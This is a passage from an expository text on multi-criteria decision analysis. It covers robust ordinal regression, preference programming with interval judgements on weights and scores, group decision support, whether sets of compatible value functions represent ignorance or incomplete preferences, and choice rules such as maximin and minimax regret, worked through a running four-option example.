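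*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) takes another approach and explains a necessary preference as a series of simple trades. In the example, one trade is enough:

1. "P is better than Q" means that 4 points on criterion 1 are worth more than 5 points on criterion 2.
2. If value rises in a straight line, 2.4 points on criterion 1 are then worth more than 3 points on criterion 2.
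3. Making this trade turns P = (9, 2, 5) into (6.6, 5, 5), which is therefore worse than P.
4. (6.6, 5, 5) dominates S = (6, 5, 4), so P is better than S.

The second step now shows the assumption, so a person can object to it, which the reduct did not let them do. Kadziński and colleagues suggest that someone who rejects an implication can withdraw or reverse the statement behind it. But a person can truthfully say they prefer P to Q and S to P if an extra point matters less to them at some scores than at others. If they followed this advice, they would withdraw a true statement and keep the false assumption.

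### When few pairs are settled

A common complaint is that the necessary relation remains nearly empty until the person has stated many preferences. Spliet and Tervonen's doubts concerned the general monotone family, in which knowing that P is better than Q does not determine the preference between any other pair. The democracy example looks more encouraging, but it assumes linear marginal value functions, which rule out much of the disagreement among compatible value functions in advance.

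Defenders of the method can reply that the necessary preference relation leaves P and R unranked because the person's statements don't determine their order. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) are both consistent with "P is better than Q", but the first set puts P ahead of R and the second puts R ahead of P.

This reply is correct, but which pairs stay open depends on the family of functions, and a wide family can leave too many open. Suppose a rival to P scores (5.1, 3, 5), which is barely better than Q on criterion 1 and much worse on criterion 2. With linear marginal value functions, "P is better than Q" implies that P is at least as good as this rival. The general family leaves the pair open, because nearly all the value gained between scores of 2 and 7 on criterion 2 might come from the step from 2 to 3. Few people have preferences like that, but if someone truly prefers P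 to Q and S to P, the comparison between P and S should stay open, as it does with the general family.

The necessary relation leaves some pairs unranked, which is a drawback for someone who needs a best guess. In Beuthe and Scannella's test with road projects, single functions chosen by simple rules ordered at least 94% of pairs correctly, so that person would lose a lot by ignoring them. But a single function doesn't show which of its rankings follow from the person's statements and which come from the rule that selected it. The necessary relation does, and for the pairs it leaves open, the person needs either another question or a separate rule for choosing.

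## Preference programming with interval judgements

A compatible set can be built from comparisons between whole options or, in an older approach, from bounds that the person puts directly on the weights and scores. Someone who can't say that cost is exactly three times as important as comfort may still be sure that it is at least twice and at most four times as important. Preference programming is the name for methods that accept such statements and compute which options are better whatever the exact values. Arbel coined the term in 1989, and Salo and Hämäläinen use it for all such methods in *Preference Programming*.

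### Bounds on weights and scores

These methods all use additive value functions. The person's statements leave a set of feasible weights and, for each option, a set of feasible scores. Each choice of weights and scores from these sets gives one compatible value function. Researchers in this field also call necessary preference "dominance", though it covers many more pairs of options than criterion-by-criterion dominance.

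The methods differ mainly in what the person may bound. ARIADNE (White and co-authors, 1984) takes lower and upper bounds on scores and linear constraints on weights. Hazen (1986) assumed that the scores were known and worked out when an option can be best. PAIRS, introduced in Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* (1992), combines ranges for scores with ranges for the ratios between weights. Later, PRIME accepted ratios of value differences, and RICH accepted partial rankings of the criteria. Newer methods, such as *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024), still allow intervals. The older and newer approaches also overlap, since Weber's HOPIE, a preference programming method, derives its bounds from comparisons of whole options.

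If scores are known only within bounds but can vary independently, a linear programme can still find the worst case for an option a against a rival b. Because no weight is negative, this case always has a at its lowest scores and b at its highest. Fixing the scores at these values leaves only the weights unknown, so no unknown weight multiplies an unknown score.

For example, P = (9, 2, 5) is better than S = (6, 5, 4) under every weighting compatible with "P is better than Q". Suppose that S's score on criterion 2 could be anything from 4 to 6. With a score of 6 and weights of (5/9, 4/9, 0), S has a value of 6 and P has a value of 5.89, so the preference is no longer necessary. The preference would still hold if the upper bound were 5.75 or less.

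People are often unsure how to score an option because they are unsure of the facts, such as how much a new road will shorten journeys. An interval for a score can therefore reflect both undecided preferences and unmeasured facts, and the calculation treats the two alike.

### Ratio judgements

A ratio judgement such as "A is two to four times as important as B" gives two linear constraints, w_A ≥ 2w_B and w_A ≤ 4w_B. In the running example, "P is better than Q" is a ratio judgement because it means that 4w₁ > 5w₂, so criterion 1 is more than 1.25 times as important as criterion 2.

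Suppose the person adds that criterion 1 is at most twice as important as criterion 2. The set of compatible weightings shrinks from four ninths of the original triangle to one ninth, and Q becomes necessarily at least as good as S. This settles the order P, Q, S and leaves only R's place open. If the person had said "at most two and a half times" instead, the order of Q and S would have stayed open, because S scores 5.71 and Q scores 5.57 with the weights (5/7, 2/7, 0).

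Morton's objection to asking how important cost is also applies when the answer is an interval. Salo and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)*, avoid this problem by asking for ratios between value differences, such as the gain from a particular price cut relative to the gain from a particular amount of extra space. Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Salo (2005), in *Decision Support by Interval SMART/SWING*, similarly use the fairy godmother's swing questions but accept intervals as answers. Morton's buyer, who valued the improvement in closeness at 0.85 of the improvement in cost, could answer "between 0.7 and 1". The buyer could also compare every improvement with the improvement in any chosen criterion, not just the most or least important one.

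### Implied bounds

Ratio judgements on some pairs of criteria limit the ratios on others. Suppose that neither A nor B is more than twice as important as the other, and that C is exactly twice as important as B. B's weight is between half and twice A's, so C's weight is between one and four times A's. (Salo and Hämäläinen's review gives the upper limit as two, which is correct only if A is also at least as important as B.)

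Salo and Hämäläinen, in *Interactive Decision Support Through Interval Judgments*, use such implied bounds to keep a person's statements consistent. Their example is a buyer choosing between a Porsche, a Honda and a Chevrolet. On cost, the buyer rates the Honda three to four times better than the Porsche, and the Chevrolet at least six times better than the Porsche. The Chevrolet must then be at least one and a half times better than the Honda, although the buyer has not compared them. Their program, INPRE, draws each judgement as a horizontal bar and shades the part that agrees with the other judgements.

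A new interval is consistent with the earlier judgements exactly when it overlaps the range they imply. Overlap is enough because the feasible set has no gaps, so the ratio takes every value between its smallest and largest. For example, the answer "P is better than Q" allows any ratio of w₁ to w₂ above 1.25. The statement "between 1 and 1.5" is consistent with that answer and narrows the range to between 1.25 and 1.5. "Between a half and 1" contradicts the earlier answer, and "at least 1" adds nothing.

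Displaying implied bounds spares the person from having to withdraw statements later, but it can also keep the analyst from discovering a false assumption. The person with bent marginal values, who truthfully preferred P to Q and S to P, would have exposed the analyst's false assumption by giving both answers. If a screen had shown in advance that only "P is better than S" was acceptable, they might have gone along with it. The analyst should therefore make the bounds easy to reject, and preferably ask some questions before displaying any.

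### Overlapping ranges and options that are never best

The car example also shows how a buyer can reach a choice before answering every question. It uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people use ratios to compare pairs of criteria and pairs of options, and the values of the options add to 1. After judging the cars on cost, performance and style, the buyer makes two statements about the criteria. The table gives each car's range of possible values.

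| Statements so far | Porsche | Honda | Chevrolet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the cars only | 0.00–0.78 | 0.00–0.36 | 0.08–1.00 |
| Cost matters less than performance and less than style | 0.40–0.78 | 0.11–0.33 | 0.08–0.42 |
| Performance matters at least three times as much as style | 0.46–0.71 | 0.15–0.33 | 0.08–0.31 |

In the last row, the Porsche's lowest value is above the highest value of either alternative, so it is the best choice. The buyer has given no exact ratio and has left several bounds open.

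Non-overlapping value ranges are sufficient for a necessary preference, but not required. After the judgement "P is better than Q", the value of P can be anywhere from 5 to 9 and the value of Q anywhere from 5 to 5.89. These ranges overlap, but P is never worse than Q because the same weights determine both values. The weights that raise Q to 5.89 also give P a value of 5.89, and the weights that lower P to 5 also give Q a value of 5.

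Pairwise comparisons can also fail to rule out an option that is never best. An option is potentially optimal if it is the best available under at least one compatible function. Before the person has given any judgements, no single option beats S under all weights, so pairwise comparisons do not rule it out. But at least one of P and Q beats S whatever the weights, as shown earlier with their mixture, so S is not potentially optimal.

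A linear programme can test whether S is potentially optimal by finding the largest margin by which S could lead all its rivals at once. This margin is −1/3, so S cannot be optimal. It occurs at the weights (5/9, 4/9, 0), where P and Q are each worth 5.89 and S is worth 5.56. After the judgement "P is better than Q", only P and R are potentially optimal.

*Modeling project preferences in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis* (Tervonen, Liesiö and Salo, 2017) applies the distinction to sets of projects competing for a budget. It uses a slightly stricter definition, which excludes a set of projects that is best only for weightings that cover no area, such as those on a line across the triangle. A small error in the person's answers could easily rule out all of those weightings.

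Discarding every option that is not potentially optimal loses nothing if the analyst will eventually learn the exact weights, because some other option will then be better. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in an earlier draft of *Preference Programming*, point out that if the choice has to come sooner, an option that is never best may still be good under all the weightings that remain. Whether to choose it depends on the decision rule.

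### Incomplete rankings

Some people are reluctant to give numbers, even as bounds. The RICH method (Salo and Punkka, 2005, *Rank Inclusion in Criteria Hierarchies*) lets them say, for example, that cost is among the three most important criteria, or that the most important criterion is either cost or quality. According to Punkka and Salo (2013, *Preference Programming with incomplete ordinal information*), such statements particularly help groups whose members can't agree on numbers.

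These statements can make the feasible set non-convex. In the running example, suppose the person says only that criterion 1 is among the top two. The weightings (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) both satisfy this, since criterion 1 comes second in each. Their midpoint, (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), does not, because criterion 1 comes last. In the triangle of weights, the statement removes a notch that runs from the bottom edge up to the centre.

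```
                   all weight on criterion 1
                              *
                             / \
                            /   \
                           /     \
                          /       \
                         /         \
                        /  allowed  \
                       /             \
                      /     _.*._     \
                     /  _.-'     '-._  \
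                    *-'  not allowed  '-*
     all weight on criterion 2     all weight on criterion 3
```

One linear programme cannot search such a region. The analyst can either run a separate linear programme for each complete ranking of the criteria that fits the statement (four here) or use a mixed-integer programme, in which binary variables select the ranking, much as they did for "P belongs in the top two".

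The notch removes a third of the weightings but settles no new pair of options, because the difference in value between two options is smallest at a corner of the triangle and the region still reaches all three corners. But an incomplete ranking can settle a pair when combined with other statements. If the person also says that criterion 2 is at least as important as criterion 3, then criterion 3 must be the least important of the three. Q is then necessarily at least as good as R, which neither statement implies alone.

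### Group decisions

Many applications of preference programming involve groups. In *On-line Group Decision Support by HIPRE 3+ Group Link*, Hämäläinen and Kettunen describe software that combines the members' judgements into intervals wide enough to include everyone's, so no one has to decide how much each member's opinion counts. If one member thinks design is twice as important as cost and another thinks it is nine times as important, the group's interval runs from 2 to 9. An index from 0 to 1 shows how wide the intervals are under each criterion, so the group can start with its largest disagreements.

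Necessary preference in the combined model is a stricter condition than unanimity, because the model may not determine how two alternatives rank even when every member ranks them the same way. Suppose one member weights the three criteria 6:2:3 and another weights them 4:2:1. Both narrowly prefer Q to S. The group's intervals allow criterion 1 to be two to three times as important as criterion 2, and two to four times as important as criterion 3. The weighting 12:4:3 takes one ratio from each member, so it fits these intervals, but it ranks S above Q.

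In *On-Line Group Decision Support by Preference Programming in Traffic Planning*, Hämäläinen and Pöyhönen (1996) tested the approach on a real planning problem in the Helsinki area. Nine groups of students compared three plans, which emphasised car traffic, public transport and the environment, on eleven criteria that included travel time, pollution, safety and total cost. In four groups, the members first built their own models, which the software then combined. The other five groups started with a shared model whose intervals were as wide as possible. All nine groups tried to narrow the intervals until one plan won.

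Five groups agreed on a plan, four of them on C and one on A. Two other groups rated A and C equally good, and two reached no decision. However, two of the groups that chose C had favoured it unanimously before they began, so only three of the seven groups that started out divided settled on a single plan.

The discussions changed people's minds. Plan B would have won a simple vote at the start in four groups, but none of the nine groups chose it in the end. In one group, three of the four members initially favoured B, but the group settled on C. The width index fell from 0.42 to 0.14 in the group that revised the most, but only from 0.50 to 0.49 in one of the undecided groups.

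It is unclear how much of this was due to the intervals, because no group negotiated without them. An hour or so of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. Most participants said that the intervals helped to direct the negotiation, but they were students with nothing at stake, using such software for the first time. Some complained that the member who controlled the mouse dominated the decision.

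Intervals can also be used to stress-test a recommendation. The usual check varies one uncertain number at a time, which can miss the combined effect of several moderate errors. With an interval around every uncertain number, the analyst can see the worst combined result, then narrow the intervals in turn to find which uncertainties matter most. *Using Intervals for Global Sensitivity and Worst Case Analyses* (Lindstedt, Hämäläinen and Mustajoki, 2004) illustrates this approach with a nuclear emergency.

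### How people give intervals

An interval judgement requires two exact numbers, although it is meant to be easier to give than a single one. Salo and Hämäläinen prefer to call the information "incomplete" rather than "imprecise" because the bounds are exact. Someone who says "at most twice" has ruled out a ratio of 2.1. In the running example, whether Q had to be at least as good as S depended on whether the limit was "at most twice" or "at most two and a half times", and few people could justify choosing one limit over the other.

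The Analytic Hierarchy Process lets people describe the strength of a preference in words and then converts each description into a single number. In *Evaluation of Environmental Policy Strategies with Imprecise Preference Information*, Pöyhönen (1994) cites experimental evidence that these numbers do not match what people mean, and recommends reading the descriptions as intervals. The analyst then has to choose the endpoints of each interval.

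Narrow intervals allow more pairs of alternatives to be ranked but are more likely to contradict each other. Wide intervals are less likely to conflict but may leave every pair unranked. Salo and Hämäläinen leave open which kind analysts should encourage. They also ask whether intervals reduce the known biases in how people judge weights or create new ones.

The Helsinki experiment tested whether people who first state their own exact preferences become attached to them and resist changing them later, as an earlier trial on energy policy had suggested. Hämäläinen and Pöyhönen found no such difference between their two procedures, but nine groups are too few to rule out this bias. They also warn that members can manipulate the result by exaggerating, which widens the group's intervals because the most extreme opinions set the ends.

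A wide interval may also mean only that the analyst has asked too few questions. Salo and Hämäläinen advise examining every option and criterion equally thoroughly, because uneven questioning can distort the result. If the analyst has asked about cost in detail but hardly about safety, the answers could still allow a weight on safety close to zero. The safest option then has a low minimum value and looks weak, even if the person cares a lot about safety.

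## Whether the set stands for ignorance or for incomplete values

A compatible set may be wide because the analyst has asked too few questions, or because the person has no settled view for more questions to uncover. After "P is better than Q", for example, some compatible functions rank P above R and others rank R above P. There are two ways to understand this disagreement:

- On the ignorance reading, the person has one complete value function, and the set records what the analyst doesn't know about it. The person prefers P, prefers R or finds them exactly equal, but the analyst can't tell which.
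- On the incompleteness reading, the person's values do not rank P and R at all. The set itself describes those values, and any single function would misdescribe them.

The linear programmes are the same whether the set stands for ignorance or for incomplete values. The interpretation affects what to do when the person can't answer a question, and when to stop asking.

### What the main authors assume

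Researchers who build decision software usually adopt the ignorance reading. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, describe the set as the system's partial knowledge of the user's true utility function. They call it "incontrovertible" that any system deciding on a user's behalf will have some uncertainty about that function. They accept that users may be unable to state their utilities fully, but still assume that a true function exists.

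Salo and Hämäläinen use the term "incomplete information" rather than "incomplete preferences", partly because further statements could, in principle, complete the information. They add that a necessary preference would still hold if more answers reduced the set to a single point.

Economists use the same logic when they infer preferences from choices. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) counts a preference between two alternatives as identified only if every candidate for the person's true preference agrees on it. The candidates are the convex preferences that extend the observed ones. (A preference is convex if mixing two bundles that are each at least as good as a third never produces something worse than the third.)

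It is harder to tell which reading Greco and colleagues hold. They write that the necessary and possible relations converge as statements accumulate, which fits the ignorance reading. But they also call P and R "incomparable" when the necessary relation doesn't rank them, and economists use that word when a person has no preference either way.

The organisational theorist James March used the term "posterior rationality" for the idea that people work out what they want partly by interpreting what they have already chosen. Many advocates of robust ordinal regression go further and deny that there is a true value function to find. On this constructive view, people form their preferences during the elicitation. They make a few comparisons, see what follows, and add to their statements or take some back. The set of compatible value functions describes an unfinished process. That process may well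 end in a complete ranking, but a different series of questions might have led the same person to a different ranking.

Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* summarises a related distinction drawn by the economist Amartya Sen. Incompleteness is tentative if the person hasn't yet reached a verdict on two options, and assertive if the person denies that the options are comparable. Tentative incompleteness fits the constructive view well, but it fits the ignorance reading only if the verdict is already implicit in the person's values. Assertive incompleteness fits the incompleteness reading, because the person is claiming that their own values don't rank the two options.

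### Multi-utility representations

The incompleteness reading has its own mathematical tradition. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory that does not assume people can compare every pair of alternatives. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau starts from incomplete preferences and derives sets of probabilities and utilities from them.

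Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 2004. It concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates it for outcomes that form a compact metric space, which any finite list of outcomes does. Write p ≿ q for "p is at least as good as q". The theorem has three conditions:

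- ≿ is reflexive and transitive.
- Independence: p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides never changes a preference.
- Continuity: if pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to p and q, then p ≿ q.

These conditions hold if and only if there is a set 𝒰 of continuous utility functions such that

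p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in 𝒰

where E_p[u] is the average utility of lottery p. This is a multi-utility representation. If the person can also compare every pair of lotteries, a single function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

The representing set is unique only in a limited sense, because adding weighted averages of its members, rescaling a member by a positive number or adding a constant to a member changes no preference. In the running example, the three corners of the triangle left by "P is better than Q" (with ties allowed) give the same preferences over gambles as all the weightings between them. So even on the incompleteness reading, a person's preferences determine only the region that the functions span, and it makes no sense to ask whether the person has three value functions or infinitely many.

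Later work found two limits to the theorem, neither of which applies with four options. Leonetti proved that the analogous result for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes holds if the set of all outcomes is countable, but can fail if it is uncountable. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) shows that a weaker continuity condition does not guarantee a representation, although any counterexample must have uncountably many dimensions.

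The necessary relation always has a multi-utility representation, because the set of compatible value functions is such a representation by definition. This is not evidence that the person's values are incomplete, because the analyst gets a relation of the same form when the person has a complete value function that the analyst doesn't know.

Without lotteries, every reflexive and transitive relation has such a representation. For each option c, let f_c(a) be 1 if a ≿ c and 0 otherwise. If a ≿ b, then by transitivity a ≿ c whenever b ≿ c, so no f_c ranks b above a. If a is not at least as good as b, then f_b(b) = 1 and f_b(a) = 0. These functions need not be additive, however, and some reflexive and transitive relations cannot be represented by any set of additive functions.

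The mathematics also fits a third case. Leonetti notes that the decision-maker may be several people, each with their own utility function. The set then describes a committee that ranks one lottery above another only when all its members do.

People may not fit either reading exactly. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experiment on choice under uncertainty, found violations of both completeness and transitivity in the same data. A multi-utility representation allows incomplete preferences, but it cannot represent someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. According to *Ever since Ellsberg*, a model that allows both violations is coherent in principle, but nobody has yet put one into the standard form for choice under uncertainty or tested it on data.

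### The fewest functions that reproduce a relation

If a set of functions describes a person's values, it is natural to look for the smallest such set. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* does this with ten countries from the 2010 democracy index and three comparisons: Malaysia over Mongolia, Singapore over Timor-Leste, and the Philippines over Papua New Guinea. Each pair that the necessary relation leaves open needs one function for each direction. The method has three stages:

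1. Find a compatible function that covers as many of these directions as possible, then another that covers as many as possible of the rest, and so on until none remain. This takes four functions.
2. Use a mixed-integer programme to find the smallest number that would do. The answer is three.
3. Among all sets of three, choose one that makes the smallest relevant gap in value as large as possible. The gap is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

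The resulting functions are useful for discussion. If someone wonders how Malaysia could rank above Singapore, the analyst can show them a function that ranks it higher. The whole difference in that function comes from political participation, where Malaysia scores 4.44 and Singapore 2.78.

However, the second and third stages give different trios of functions that reproduce the same necessary relation, so the three functions do not describe the person's values. One function in the second-stage trio puts more than 99 per cent of the weight on the electoral process, while no function in the third-stage trio puts more than 32 per cent on it.

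A minimal set of value functions can reproduce the necessary relation and still rank a gamble unanimously when the full compatible set does not. In the running example, the weightings (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) form such a minimal set. If the values are also utilities, both weightings give an even chance of P or R a higher expected utility than Q for certain, 6 against 5 and 6.9 against 5. But the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) are also compatible, and they give Q the higher expected utility, 5.8 against 5.

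### "I cannot choose between P and R"

Suppose the person has said that P is better than Q. The analyst then asks the person to compare P and R, and the person replies, "I cannot choose." The analyst can treat this reply in three ways.

When a person can't say how two options compare, the simplest approach is to ignore the reply and leave the set of compatible value functions as it was. Ersek Uyanık treats a person who can't answer some of the questions as a case of incomplete information, and uses software to find a model that fits the answers they did give. UTA-GMS can only ignore the reply, because its input has constraints only for "better" and "equally good", even though its output can leave two options incomparable.

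Researchers who study language models also discard such replies. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives models moral dilemmas with two possible actions and lets them answer "Equal" or "Depends", which they can also use when they cannot decide. It counts both answers in a separate neutrality rate and excludes them from the rankings. This treats a considered judgement that two actions are equally good in the same way as an inability to judge.

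The analyst could instead record the reply as indifference, which adds the equation U(P) = U(R), or 6w₁ = 3w₂ + 4w₃. The triangle of compatible weightings then shrinks to a line segment from (0.4, 0, 0.6) to about (0.37, 0.30, 0.33), which settles all four open pairs. P and R tie for first place, Q comes third and S last, so a person who said they couldn't compare two options now has a complete ranking of all four.

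The third way is to take the reply at face value. If the person's values do not rank P and R, the set that describes them must include at least one function with U(P) > U(R) and at least one with U(R) > U(P). This is a condition on the whole set, so no constraint on a single function can express it. The analyst can check it with two linear programmes, one for each inequality. Here both programmes find such a function, so the analyst does not need to remove any functions from the set.

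Recording the reply makes a difference only when the person says more. Suppose they later say that Q is better than R. Since they prefer P to Q, every remaining function now ranks P above R. An analyst who ignored the earlier reply accepts this as progress, while one who recorded it sees a conflict and can ask whether the person has since made up their mind or spoke too quickly about Q and R.

If a person's values are incomplete, a comparison between two options rules some value functions out of the set. A refusal to compare them shows that the set contains at least one function that ranks the first option higher and at least one that ranks the second higher, but it doesn't identify those functions.

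### The small-improvement test

Philosophers and economists have a standard test for telling indifference from incompleteness, which is to improve one option slightly and ask again. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies it to a consumer who prefers neither of two bundles, one with three apples and four oranges, the other with one apple and seven oranges. If the consumer were indifferent, any improvement to one bundle would make it the better of the two, so if they still have no preference after a small improvement, the original bundles were not equally good.

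In the running example, raising P by half a point on every criterion gives P⁺ = (9.5, 2.5, 5.5), which is worth exactly 0.5 more than P under every weighting. P⁺ must therefore be better than R if P and R are equally good, but it need not be if the person's values do not rank P and R. Within the compatible set, the difference U(P⁺) − U(R) can still be anything from −3.5 to 6.5.

If the person prefers P⁺ to P but still can't choose between P⁺ and R, the analyst was wrong to record their first reply as indifference. The analyst should at least ask them to compare P⁺ with R before adding an equation that settles four pairs at once.

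The test doesn't prove that the person's values are incomplete, because the person may have trouble noticing small differences. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, provide separate models for random error, limited ability to tell close options apart, and several conflicting utilities, which their software can learn from choices. They class all three as departures from rationality. By contrast, Leonetti credits Aumann and the economist Truman Bewley with the view that rationality may not require complete preferences.

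Limited discernment could explain the replies. Suppose the person has the single weighting (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) but can't detect differences in value smaller than 1. P is then worth 6.3, P⁺ 6.8 and R 6.2, so the person can't choose between R and either version of P.

This explanation also implies that the person can't tell P⁺ from P, which differ by only 0.5. If they immediately prefer P⁺, a fixed threshold can't fully explain their judgements. But P⁺ is better on every criterion, so they can see that it is better without weighing anything. They may notice smaller differences when one option dominates than when they have to trade criteria against each other.

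Larger improvements help somewhat in distinguishing incomplete values from a single weighting with a threshold. If the person's values are the whole remaining triangle, P stays unranked against R until P's score on criterion 3 rises from 5 to 9. The person with a single weighting and a threshold of 1 would choose P once that score reached 6.8. With a threshold of 2.1, however, that person would remain undecided until the score reached 9, just like the person with incomplete values.

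Researchers sometimes use the word "incomplete" for both cases. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) uses it for the preferences of people who have a complete underlying order but can distinguish two alternatives only if the two are far enough apart in that order. Closer alternatives count as "incomparable or indifferent". If the order is P, R, Q, S and the required distance is two places, a person can tell P from Q but not P from R or R from Q.

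### When to stop asking

If the set stands for the analyst's ignorance, every true answer brings the analyst closer to the person's value function, and enough suitable questions should shrink the set towards a single point. The analyst may stop early because more questions aren't worth the effort, but there is more to learn until only one point remains.

When the set stands for a person's incomplete values, it should shrink only until it matches them. If the whole triangle left by "P is better than Q" represents those values, the analyst has finished. Shrinking the set further makes the description worse, even though the ranking looks more definite.

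Forcing the person to choose is then a mistake. Suppose they have to pick P or R, and they pick R. Recording this as "R is better than P" eliminates 11/15 of the compatible weightings, and the rest all give the order R, P, Q, S. If they had picked P, the analyst would have eliminated only 4/15, and R's place relative to Q and S would have stayed open. In both cases, the analyst uses a choice that may have been arbitrary to discard functions that belonged in the set.

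Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to act whether or not they have finished judging. Someone with two job offers and a deadline will take one of them, even if they can't say it is better. Their choice therefore doesn't show that they ranked that job higher. This also matters for AI systems that infer what people want from their choices in assistance games.

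### Whether answers can settle the matter

An analyst cannot tell from answers alone which reading is right. Suppose a person makes some comparisons and declines to make others, and a set of value functions fits all of this on the incompleteness reading. Someone who has exactly one value function, which could be any function in that set, could give the same replies by making the same comparisons and keeping quiet about the rest. The two people differ in why they declined, and the analyst has to judge this from other evidence.

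Conversely, if a person with incomplete values must always answer, they could use the same arbitrary value function whenever their values don't rank two options. Their choices would then look exactly like those of someone with complete values.

Some patterns still make one reading more plausible. If a person can't choose between P and R today, but works through the criteria tomorrow and prefers P, the first reply was probably tentative, though it's unclear whether they discovered a preference or formed one. If their ranking changes when the analyst asks the same questions in another order, this favours the constructive view, although careless answers could have the same effect. If they remain undecided after long reflection and substantial improvements to P, and explain that the options are good in ways they can't trade off, the incompleteness reading becomes more convincing.

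One of the two possible mistakes is easier to undo than the other. An analyst who wrongly treats complete values as incomplete keeps too many functions and may leave the person without a recommendation, but another question can fix this. If the analyst instead wrongly treats incomplete values as complete, they discard functions that belong in the set, and later questions can't restore them unless the analyst recorded why they were removed. It is therefore safer to record "I had to pick one, and I picked R" separately from "R is better than P", and to remove functions only on the basis of the second statement.

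## Choosing one option when the value functions disagree

Once the person has said "P is better than Q", only P and R can still come first, and neither comes first under every compatible weighting. A person who has to choose now needs a rule that goes beyond the necessary relation. Some rules treat certain value functions as more probable than others, but the rules below need only the compatible set.

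### Central weights and value ranges

The simplest approach is to use one function to represent the whole set. A natural candidate is the average of the three corners of the remaining triangle of weightings, about (0.52, 0.15, 0.33). Weights near the middle of the set, like these, are called central weights. Here they give P a value of 6.6 and no other option more than 5.3, so P is chosen. If a person has only ranked three criteria by importance, the same averaging gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Salo and Hämäläinen object that this turns an incomplete statement into exact numbers that no longer show how incomplete it was.

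Any function that stands for the set in this way is a representative value function, and it need not lie near the middle of the set. One proposal in robust ordinal regression is to choose the function that shows the necessary preferences most clearly, by maximising the smallest gap in value between the options in each preferred pair. In the running example, the necessary preferences are P over Q and P over S, and the smaller gap is largest when criterion 1 has all the weight. The resulting function shows both preferences clearly, but it ranks R last, although R comes first under 4/15 of the compatible weightings.

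Other rules use the range of values each option can take. Maximin picks the option with the highest guaranteed value, and maximax picks the one with the highest possible value. A compromise is to pick the option whose range has the highest midpoint.

| Measure | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value (maximin) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | P or Q |
| Highest possible value (maximax) | 9 | 5.89 | 9 | 6 | P or R |
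| Midpoint of the range | 7 | 5.44 | 6 | 5 | P |
| Value at the central weights | 6.63 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 5.19 | P |

According to Salo and Hämäläinen, rules based on central values tend to do better in simulations when the aim is to minimise average loss. They say this result depends on assumptions, such as uncorrelated options, and that the literature does not settle which rule suits which decision. Group members may defend whichever rule favours the option they already like, so it can help to agree on the rule before asking any questions.

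A weakness of maximin is that its choice can depend entirely on a function under which every option does badly. Suppose X is worth 9 and Y is worth 3 under one function, while X is worth 1 and Y is worth 1.1 under another. Maximin picks Y, giving up a possible gain of 6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in infrastructure planning. If every plan is expensive in one disaster scenario, the rule picks the cheapest plan in that scenario, even if the plans barely differ there.

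### Minimax regret

Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each option with the best one the person could have had instead. Savage introduced the rule in 1951 for decisions in which the state of the world is unknown. Boutilier and colleagues apply it to a system that doesn't know a user's utility function. "Regret" here is the value the user loses through the system's ignorance, and has nothing to do with how the user feels. They define it in three stages, written here for options x and y and functions U in the compatible set:

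- Pairwise regret: R(x, y) = the maximum over U of U(y) − U(x)
- Maximum regret: MR(x) = the maximum over all available y of R(x, y)
- Minimax regret: MMR = the minimum over all available x of MR(x)

The pairwise regret R(x, y) equals D(y, x), which determines whether y is possibly at least as good as x. The analyst can therefore reuse the linear programmes for the necessary and possible relations. In the running example, checking the three corners of the triangle is enough (with ties between P and Q allowed).

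| Option chosen | Regret against P | against Q | against R | against S | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1/3 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| R | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| S | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

P and Q tie, although the person has said that P is better than Q, because the rule considers only the worst case. For both options, that is a loss of 4 to R, when criterion 3 has all the weight. The necessary relation should break the tie in favour of P. This is always safe, because if a is necessarily at least as good as b, choosing a never loses more than choosing b, whichever value function is right. The same argument justifies breaking the tie this way under maximin.

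Minimax regret can even choose an option that is never best. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and nothing is known about the two weights. The maximum regrets are 10, 10 and 6, so the rule picks (4, 4), although at least one of the other two is worth 5 or more under any weights. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios, in which no assignment of probabilities would make the minimax choice the cheapest on average. Whether this counts against the rule depends on what the person wants, since someone who needs to avoid a large mistake may reasonably prefer (4, 4).

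Products assembled from many parts can be configured in too many ways to list in a table. For such cases, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, start with a few value functions and find the option with the smallest maximum regret against them. They then search for the value function and rival option that give this choice the highest regret. If that regret is higher than before, they add the function to the set and repeat. They also allow for words whose meaning varies between users. For example, a "safe" car may mean one with air bags and child restraints to a parent, but one with good brakes and roll bars to a fast driver. They therefore compute the worst case over the possible definitions as well as the possible weights.

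### The case for minimising regret

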